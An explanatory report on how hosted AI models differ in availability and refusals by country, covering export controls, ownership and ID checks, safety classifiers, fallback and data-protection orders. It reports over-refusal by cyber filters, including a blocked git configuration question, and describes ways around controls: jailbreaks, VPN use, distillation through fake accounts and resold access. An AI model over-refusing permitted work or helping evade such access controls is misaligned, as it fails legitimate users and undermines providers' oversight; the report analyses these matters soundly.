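# Why hosted AI models are available, and refuse, differently from country to country, and what this means for cyber defenders

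## What is a hosted AI model, and at which points can a request be turned down?

A hosted AI model runs on the servers of its provider (the company that offers it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) or of a cloud company. People use it over the internet, either by typing into a website or app or by having their own software send requests through an API, an interface for programs. They never get a copy of the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the files that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

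Hosted and open-weight models differ in who controls them after release. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines run by the provider or its cloud partner, so the provider can inspect the request, change how the model answers, or switch the model off. Such changes reach every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering the files but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

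A hosted model can quickly become unavailable, or return with stricter filtering, without the customer changing anything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government placed them under export controls, which can require a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or people. The order required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter, which blocks one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

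### The models, and what defenders do with them

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations must apply for it and pass a review. The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic presented on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defensive security work, had access to Mythos. An October 6 update to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* added Mythos models to the company's wider scheme for verified security professionals. Claude Opus, a third Anthropic line, is less capable than Fable and matters here mainly as a substitute for it.

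OpenAI's model names combine a generation number with a type. GPT-5.6 Sol was its general-purpose model in the summer of 2026, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version with further training for security work, available only to approved users. The current generation is GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that both launched on November 17 and that both meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At the same time, OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber assistance and acknowledged that this may hinder some legitimate security work.

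The people most exposed to such limits are defenders, the people and organisations that protect computer systems, including by attacking them with permission. OpenAI sorts their work with models into three groups. The first is securing software under development, where a model scans code for flaws and writes patches. The second is day-to-day defence, such as searching logs for signs of an intruder, sorting alerts by urgency, and analysing malware to learn what it does. The third is authorised offensive testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system to find out whether a criminal could. "Authorised" means that the tester owns or operates the system, or has explicit permission to test it.

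Nearly all of this is dual use (useful for both protection and attack). A defender can use an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, to show a hospital that it must patch a server tonight, and an intruder could use the same code to break into that server. A provider that sees only the request often cannot tell whether it came from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder. Anthropic draws the line roughly between repair and attack for its generally available models. According to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone may use these models to review code, patch known problems, look for flaws in their own source code and triage alerts, but malware analysis and exploit testing may be blocked.

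Such blocks are based on the provider's usage policy, which sets out what its models may and may not be used for. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind customers to both its usage policy and a separate policy on the countries where it allows use of its service, though quite different mechanisms enforce the two.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A user who does not get the answer they wanted from a hosted model has met one of three things.

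- **No access.** The person or organisation cannot use the model at all. Everyone was in this position with Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1.
- **Weaker access.** The user gets a less capable model, or the same model under tighter safeguards. A defender who has Fable but not Mythos is in this position.
- **Refusal.** The user has the model, and it or the systems around it decline all or part of a particular request.

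Rewording a prompt doesn't help someone whose country isn't supported, and someone whose request concerns a working exploit may still be refused after moving to another country. If one user gets a login error and a user in another country gets a normal answer, that shows availability differs between the two countries, but not whether the model would treat the two users' requests differently.

### The route of one request

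Suppose an analyst at a hospital finds a suspicious script in an email attachment and wants to ask a model what it does. The analyst must pass up to eight checks to get an answer. The table lists them in rough order, because no provider publishes an official sequence and some checks overlap in time.

| Check | Does the user's country count? | What the user notices | Usual result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
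| Location and payment | Yes, directly | Login error, refused payment, suspended account | No access |
| Ownership of the customer | The owner's country does | Perhaps nothing until the account closes | No access |
| Identity | The document shows who issued it | A request for photo ID, sometimes a selfie | No access |
| Model version on offer | Sometimes | A missing model, or an application form | Weaker access |
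| The model's trained refusals | Only if something in the conversation reveals it | The model declines in words | Refusal |
| Safety classifiers | No published role | A delay, a notice or an error | Refusal |
| Fallback | No published role | A notice and a label on the answer | Weaker access |
| Later account review | No published role | An error code or a ban | No access |

**Location and payment.** According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, people who use or offer ChatGPT or the API from an unsupported country risk having their account blocked or suspended, and a payment method from such a country also leads to a block. A customer from a supported country may be unable to log in on a trip abroad, and may keep seeing the error after returning home until they clear their browser's stored data. The check evidently relies at least partly on technical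 traces of where a device has been, rather than where its owner lives.

A hospital in a supported country can still be refused because of who owns it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any organisation, wherever it operates, if companies based in unsupported regions own more than half of it, directly or through other firms. A private hospital in Madrid would be barred if a Chinese company held 51% of it through subsidiaries. The nationality of the analyst making the request would be irrelevant. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced the rule but didn't describe how the company finds out who owns an organisation, so it is hard to know how often the rule leads to a refusal.

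**Identity.** Anthropic asks for proof of identity in a few situations, for instance when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need an original government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Documents from most countries are accepted. They show the country of issue, but a driving licence is weak evidence of nationality, and Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm identity and to meet its safety and legal obligations. Most failures have simple causes, such as a blurry photo, and the user can try again.

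**The model version on offer.** Our analyst, now logged in, sees Fable in the menu but not Mythos. Country can matter here too. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in late June, first to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that approval applies to a particular person or project, and that knowing a restricted model's name does not give access to it.

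**Trained refusals.** Once the request reaches the model, the model may decline it because its developer trained it to decline requests of that sort. The refusal comes as ordinary text. For example, when one of OpenAI's test prompts asked for a tool to get around the password store on Apple computers and decrypt browser cookies, GPT-5.6 Sol replied that it could not provide such code.

Refusals that seem to come from the outer filters can come from the model itself, and OpenAI has published figures that help to separate the two. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal outer safeguards, and 2.0% without those safeguards, which OpenAI removes for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained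 to refuse less, completed 95.0%. On these requests, then, the model's training accounted for nearly all the resistance. But OpenAI wrote the test, and it covers the aggressive end of security work, so the same proportions cannot be assumed for a question about a suspicious script.

A model works from the text it receives, which may reveal the user's country through the language or a remark about an employer. Whether this changes the model's answers has to be tested, and differences between user accounts can distort the results. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Two people can therefore send identical words to the same model and get different answers because their accounts have different standing. If they live in different countries, the result will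 look like a national difference.

**Safety classifiers.** Classifiers are smaller AI systems that work alongside the model, checking requests and answers, and can block them. They exist partly because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so it combines several imperfect defences. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 and cover everything that goes into the model, including files and web search results. An analyst who asks an innocent question may therefore be blocked because the attached file contains malware.

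What users see when a request is checked varies by product. OpenAI's products may pause for an extra check and then either continue or withhold the content. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about this check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about configuration options for git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and getting an error that cited "violative cyber content" and pointed to an application form for security professionals. Neither company's help page on these checks lists the user's country as a trigger, which is some evidence, but not proof, that country plays no part.

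**Fallback.** When a request to Fable is blocked, Anthropic's apps by default pass it to a less capable model, which for offensive cybersecurity on Fable 5 and 5.1 is Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Opus has filters too, and if they also block the request, the user gets a refusal instead of a weaker model's answer. Users can turn the switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

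Programs that use the API get no automatic fallback unless their developer sets one up. Without one, a blocked request returns status code 200, the usual web code for success, and a stop reason indicating the block. A hospital's alert-sorting software that checked only the status code could miss the refusal. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI left more of the fallback decision to the user by showing a message that offered a retry on a faster model, which might handle complex requests less well.

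**Later account review.** The last check can come after the analyst has received an answer. OpenAI monitors API traffic to its most cyber-capable models for suspicious patterns and revokes access for seven days if they pass a certain threshold. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". Customers who need access sooner can appeal to support. If the customer's software gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so one analyst's malware samples could leave an entire hospital without access for a week.

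## Where can the leading models be used, and why are some countries and owners excluded?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of countries and territories where people may use their models. None of the lists includes mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Syria. The lists differ on more than a dozen other countries, many of them poor or at war. The table shows the main differences as of spring and summer 2026.

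| Place | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's Claude | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau | No | No | No |
| Russia, Belarus | No | No | No |
| Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore, Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

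The list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is the shortest, omitting more than a dozen countries where OpenAI supports its API. It also seems stable, because Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions and found them identical.

OpenAI lists only the places it supports, treats all others as unsupported, and doesn't explain why any particular one is excluded. It supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", which are probably the Russian-occupied regions under US sanctions. The list in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* is longer than the one for the API because it adds territories such as Bermuda and Greenland, but both lists omit China, Russia, Iran and the rest of that group.

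Google's list covers the Gemini API and AI Studio, a website for building with Google's models. Google advises people in places not on the list to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud service. This is probably why Google could tell the Financial Times in July 2026 that its AI products were available in Hong Kong, which isn't on the list.

A provider may leave a country out for reasons other than distrust. When Anthropic opened its Claude website to users in 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat noted that Canada wasn't one of them. Google's Bard chatbot wasn't available in Canada either, though ChatGPT was. The absence of a country like Ethiopia from Anthropic's list could therefore reflect legal caution, fear of fraud or low priority.

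### How the providers enforce their lists

Until mid-2024, many developers in China used OpenAI's API even though China wasn't on OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI then warned them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on July 9, 2024. Since then, providers have added checks on more than the connection.

**Network location.** A connection's network address shows roughly where it comes from. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, users see an error if they try to open an account, or create the key that a program needs for the API, from an unsupported place. This check is easy to run but weak, because a VPN, which relays traffic through another country, hides the real location. Providers look for VPN use. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) mentions reports from early October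 of blocks on people in Russia and other unsupported places who had reached Claude through a VPN.

When a card payment fails, Anthropic advises the customer to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and that Anthropic accepts payment from that country. A foreign bank card is harder to get than a VPN, but checking cards doesn't cover people on free accounts, and it shows where a card comes from rather than who is using the model.

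Anthropic began asking some customers for photo ID in April 2026. The co-founder of a start-up in Beijing told The Information that he had lost access to Claude Code that month, though he didn't know whether the new check was the cause. Within days he had moved to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI also prohibited customers in China, but it didn't ask for ID.

It is hard to tell how widely Anthropic uses this check. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June that it applied to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that by November, logging in from an unsupported place or reselling access without authorisation could also trigger a check. Anthropic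 had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

A user who fails the identity check may lose the account. In October 2026, several Russian citizens living abroad wrote online that Anthropic had suspended them right after they uploaded their passports. One lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and Anthropic had charged him or her for a subscription two days earlier. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia, which, like New Zealand, are on Anthropic's list of supported countries. A user in Georgia published a message in which Anthropic cited "signals" of usage-policy violations without saying what they were. Another user appealed unsuccessfully and could only export old chats.

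Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that their nationality caused the suspensions, and nobody has authenticated the published message. Meduza pointed out that Anthropic's policy on supported regions doesn't mention nationality or citizenship. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the check and kept their access, while one described passing on October 31 and losing the account after a second check on November 12.

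Anthropic may be treating the passport as a clue to where someone lives and weighing it against other clues, since a flat ban on certain passports wouldn't produce that pattern. Meduza described bans on people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which would fit this explanation. This is a guess, though. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints by late October, and people are more likely to post about a suspension than about a check that went smoothly.

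### Anthropic's ownership rule

None of these checks stops a company in an unsupported country from buying through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic meant to close that route with its majority-ownership rule of September 4, 2025. The rule excludes any organisation controlled from an unsupported place through its ownership. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this "includes" organisations with a direct or indirect majority owner there, which suggests that a smaller stake could also count if it brought control.

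Anthropic gave several reasons. Companies controlled by authoritarian states may be legally required to share data or work with intelligence services, and can find it hard to refuse wherever they operate. Their subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving a foreign military. They could also train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation, and then compete with companies from the United States and its allies.

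The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reported that no major US AI company had made such a change before. An Anthropic executive expected to lose some business to competitors. The estimated effect on global revenue was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when the company's annual revenue was running at a little over $5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) discussed the decision alongside the public campaign by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for technological sanctions on China.

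In November 2026, Russian outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working in other countries. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had announced a new version of the company's rules from November 12, but Meduza traced the supposed ban to rules already in force. According to Meduza's summary, those rules bar anyone physically in an unsupported region from using Claude. They also bar companies registered there and their employees, even employees in supported countries, as well as companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake.

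### A worked example in Singapore

Suppose a payments company in Singapore wants a model to help its security team review code. A technology group in Hangzhou, in mainland China, owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 80% of the payments company. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are both on Anthropic's list, so the payments company would pass a location check.

Whether the Hangzhou group owns more than half of the Singapore firm depends on how indirect ownership is calculated. Multiplying the stakes gives 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%, just under half. But the Hangzhou group can outvote all other shareholders in the holding company, which can do the same in the Singapore firm, so the Hangzhou group controls both. For a similar rule on companies owned by people under sanctions, the US Treasury traces majority stakes through each link instead of multiplying them. Anthropic's announcement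 didn't specify a method, but its rule is about control, so the Singapore firm should expect to be excluded.

If the Hangzhou group cut its stake in the holding company to 40%, the firm would pass the majority test. It might still fail the broader test if, say, special voting rights left the group in charge.

Access depends on the security team's employer, not on the members' nationality. Suppose the Hangzhou group sends one of its engineers to work in the Singapore office for a year. That engineer still works for a company registered in China and so can't use Claude, even if the group has sold its whole stake in the Singapore firm and the firm's own employees have full access.

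### What OpenAI and Google do about overseas affiliates

The same payments company could probably buy from OpenAI or Google. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

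OpenAI defended the sales, telling the newspaper, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but lets companies with Chinese owners or managers use its products in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation.

In June 2026 OpenAI cut off some of these customers, suspending API access for users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, and reported the matter to the US government. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, this became public only after the Financial Times got in touch. The suspension shows that OpenAI's monitoring can lead to action, but outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted in time without knowing how much data those users had already collected.

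Google relies more on its terms of use, which forbid distillation. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reported that Google conceded that geographical limits alone can't control access, because users can easily get around them. Anthropic excludes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as well as their head offices, but it admitted to the same newspaper that its ban was hard to enforce.

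### Do the same limits apply through cloud companies?

Customers can buy access to some models from cloud providers as well as from the developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Claude, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models.

On paper, Claude has the same limits when customers use it through a cloud service. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the ownership rule covers organisations that use Claude this way. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also applies to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers.

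The limits have been looser in practice. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including the payments group Ant, had been using Claude tools through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, Anthropic was moving to shut these routes. A likely weakness is that the cloud company signs the contract and knows the customer, while Anthropic sees the requests. It is not publicly known how thoroughly Amazon, Microsoft and Google investigate their customers' owners.

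Similarly, when OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said that it had not changed its offer of OpenAI models to eligible business customers there. That offer may have changed since. Still, a company that can't open an account with a developer may be able to get the same model from a cloud provider, so a user who reports that a model "works in my country" may have access under the cloud provider's rules rather than the developer's.

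### Which exclusions does the law require?

Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", a phrase that covers both restrictions the company must impose and ones it has chosen to impose.

**Sanctions** create the clearest legal duty to exclude a country. The United States has long kept broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and an American company that sold AI services there without permission would risk heavy penalties. Sanctions on Russia and Belarus are extensive but fall short of a full embargo, so the law explains only part of those exclusions. The United States has no general embargo on mainland China or Hong Kong.

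Sanctions don't fully explain which countries are excluded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies under the same sanctions law, yet of the three, only Google supports Venezuela and only OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Myanmar. If the law banned all service to those countries, none of the three could offer it. Washington ended its general sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, although some export controls remained, and a year later all three companies still excluded the country. Caution probably explains some of these exclusions, since a provider with few customers in a country has little reason to pay lawyers to find out exactly which services are legal there.

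US law doesn't forbid most sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that US export controls apply to named organisations and places, and that Singapore isn't one of those places. Being on the 1260H list doesn't bring a company under those controls. So Anthropic's ownership rule and OpenAI's decision to keep serving such customers are both choices. A government order can remove that choice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes one that did, a June 2026 directive on foreign nationals.

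**Compelled cooperation with a state.** No US law required Anthropic to act on the worry that a state could force a company to cooperate, but recent events lend that worry some support. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, had become a Singapore company, but Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing decided it had jurisdiction because Manus still had a presence in China. If a government can reach a company that has moved its legal home, registering a subsidiary in Singapore offers little protection from that government.

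The case also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's ownership test. The test depends on who holds a majority stake, but Beijing cared about the presence in China. A company with engineers in Shanghai and mostly American shareholders could come under the same pressure and still pass. A Singapore retailer that uses a model to answer questions about deliveries would fail if its majority owner were Chinese, even though it has little to offer an intelligence service.

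A state that pressured a customer could get the customer's chat records and any software the customer had built with the model, or it could use the customer's account. It couldn't get the model itself. The risk is real but smaller than that of model theft, and it depends a lot on who the customer is.

Providers have the most evidence about **distillation**, which also shows how poorly the access limits work. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, but its largest published accusation concerns Alibaba. The Next Web reported that Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) dates the accusation to mid-June 2026.

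These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stricter controls on its Chinese rivals, and no one else can check them against its logs. If they are roughly right, each account averaged about 1,150 interactions, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. That would help explain why such a campaign is hard to detect by looking at one account at a time.

Alibaba was already excluded under the 2025 rule. If the accusation is true, the rule made access less convenient but did not prevent it. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes other evidence that people get around the restrictions. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented an open market in China for resold access to Claude, at prices as low as a tenth of the official one.

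OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies can't be compared on results, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures. One argument for OpenAI's approach is that a customer who signs up under its real name is easier to watch than one using thousands of false accounts. However, a company with a legitimate account may be able to collect a lot of answers before anyone objects.

**Competition.** One reason Anthropic gave for its restrictions is that it doesn't want to help companies under authoritarian control compete with American and allied ones. No law requires it to refuse these companies, and it expected to lose revenue by doing so. But a refusal by one provider achieves little if another will sell to the same customer. The founder in Beijing replaced Claude Code with Codex over a weekend, and the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could buy from OpenAI and Google. Chinese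 companies also have strong models of their own, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

Anthropic has therefore asked the US government for wider export controls on AI software, which would bind its competitors too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. A law would stop customers from switching to another American provider, but it wouldn't eliminate false accounts.

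### Are ownership and residence poor guides to intent?

One objection to these rules is that they take little account of what a person wants to do. The Russian programmer in New Zealand had been using Claude for development work and personal projects. A security analyst at a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore wants to keep patients' records safe, just like an analyst at the hospital next door. A criminal in a supported country, with a local card and passport, passes every check on location, payment and identity. OpenAI's remark about nationality reflects part of this objection.

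A defender of Anthropic's rule would reply that it was meant to address what a government can force a business to do, not the business's intent. Anthropic stated that this pressure exists regardless of the "personal preferences" of the people who work there. The analyst in Singapore may be honest and still have to hand over data if the parent company demands it. A provider also can't see intentions, but it can find out where a company is registered and, with some effort, who owns it.

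I find this reply fairly convincing for large subsidiaries of companies that a state already directs.

The case for exclusion is weaker for a small, majority Chinese-owned firm whose work would interest no government, but Anthropic's rule applies regardless of what a customer does.

The reply is very weak for individuals. A Russian citizen in New Zealand has no parent company in Moscow, and Anthropic's written policy would let that person use Claude. If Anthropic does treat a passport as a sign of where someone lives, it is using weak evidence of residence, which is itself weak evidence of risk. People who have left Russia or China but don't yet hold a permanent residence permit would be the most likely to lose access by mistake. A rental contract or local tax record would be better evidence of residence, although the user who appealed in October apparently did not succeed.

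The main alternative to excluding customers by ownership is monitoring what accounts do, which works better against distillation than against compelled cooperation. Copying a model takes many requests, and the provider can look for patterns in them. If a subsidiary secretly passes its chat records to its parent company, the provider's logs don't show it, so the provider has little evidence of that risk besides who owns the customer.

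## How do the laws of the user's country change what is offered or refused?

A government can restrict a hosted model even when the provider is willing to offer it in that country. It can order the provider to stop handling residents' data, or forbid a public launch until officials have approved the service, and either step can leave users with no access. Other laws have narrower effects. In response, a provider may withhold one function from a region or refuse one kind of content only where it is illegal.

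### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Data-protection law applies to chatbots because users type personal details into them and because developers train models on text about real people. The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies outside the Union that offer a service to people inside it.

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The authority cited the leak and concerns about OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, its privacy information and its lack of age checks. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI suspended access from Italy.

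Italy's data protection authority said it would lift its ban on ChatGPT if, by April 30, OpenAI met its demands on transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI's changes included a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training and an age check for Italian users. The service returned on April 28 (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023).

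The legal case went on for almost three more years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A Rome court annulled both penalties on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, before the fine, so the court held that the case belonged with the Irish authority, which could still take up the original complaints.

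The 2023 ban led OpenAI to give users more control over their data within a month, and the later annulment of the fine didn't undo that. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) nevertheless sums up the European enforcement record as "a lot of noise". Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR raises European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with those of American firms.

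### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had millions of downloads in January 2025. It asked DeepSeek for information on January 28. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the authority then checked for itself and found that DeepSeek's app was no longer in the app stores, but the website still opened in Italy and existing users could still log in. This was enough for the GDPR to apply to DeepSeek. The authority ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. The company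 also stored the data in China and had no representative in the EU.

Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* explains why the order had only a partial effect. Italian law lets authorities make internet providers block sites for illegal betting or pirated football, but not for breaches of privacy law. The Garante wrote to an association of providers to point out the offence. The association said it was open to talks, but it had no duty to act and blocked nothing.

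By December 2025 the AGCM, Italy's consumer protection and competition authority, was treating DeepSeek as an ordinary service on the Italian market. It had opened a case because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its answers may be false. It accepted DeepSeek's offer to display a warning in Italian and to show Italian terms of use to anyone with an Italian network address (AGCM, 2025). The AGCM noted that this would be the first time DeepSeek had customised its site for a particular country. While preparing the decision, AGCM staff wrote to the chatbot in Italian and it replied, ten months after another Italian authority, the Garante, had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing data from Italy.

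The Garante has not announced that it has lifted the order, so the ban appears to remain formally in force. The Rome ruling that helped OpenAI is unlikely to help DeepSeek, which told the AGCM that it has no offices outside China. Without a European head office, DeepSeek has no lead authority that could take over the case from Italy, but the Garante also has no local office to act against. OpenAI obeyed the Garante and later won against it in court, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any power over it and kept its website open.

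South Korea's data-protection commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while fixing how it handled personal data, and DeepSeek agreed. The app was removed from South Korean app stores on February 15, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that people who had already downloaded it could still use it, although the commission advised them not to enter personal information.

In April the commission published its findings. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or asking their permission. One, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on April 10. It had already added a way for users to opt out of training.

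DeepSeek app downloads resumed in Korea on April 28, with a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* quoted an official who could not yet confirm that the prompts already sent abroad had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025.

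South Korea's recommendation was not binding at first, but the law treats a recommendation like an order if the company accepts it within ten days. Two cases are limited evidence, but the recommendation probably worked better than Italy's ban because DeepSeek wanted to return to South Korean app stores, whereas it had told Italy that it had no plans for the Italian market.

The evidence in these two cases mostly suggests that the measures were meant to protect users rather than keep Chinese products out. Italy had used the same law against an American company two years earlier. The head of the South Korean investigation said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission. The commission let DeepSeek back once it had changed its practices, so exclusion was probably not the aim.

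### China's register and content rules

China requires many AI services to file with the authorities before they open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other central bodies in July 2023, and they took effect in August. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), they apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that builds or uses a model only for its own work. A bank in Shanghai could therefore give its security team an internal model without filing it as a public service.

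The duty to file applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Providers of these services must also carry out a security assessment. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model follows a simpler process and registers the app with its local regulator.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or functions at the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) added 48 services and 46 apps for January and February. Digital Policy Alert recorded another 72 services and 49 apps for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530. Filing is evidently routine for Chinese companies, even if it takes work.

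The content rules are broad. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, summarises them as a duty to keep generated content in line with "socialist core values" and free of illegal, harmful or false information. Article 4 forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the country's image. It also bans obscenity and the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, which many other countries restrict too.

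In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that set refusal targets for these rules. A provider must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political.

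China regulates over-refusal as well as forbidden content, which is unusual. But the limit on over-refusal protects only questions the authorities are willing to have answered.

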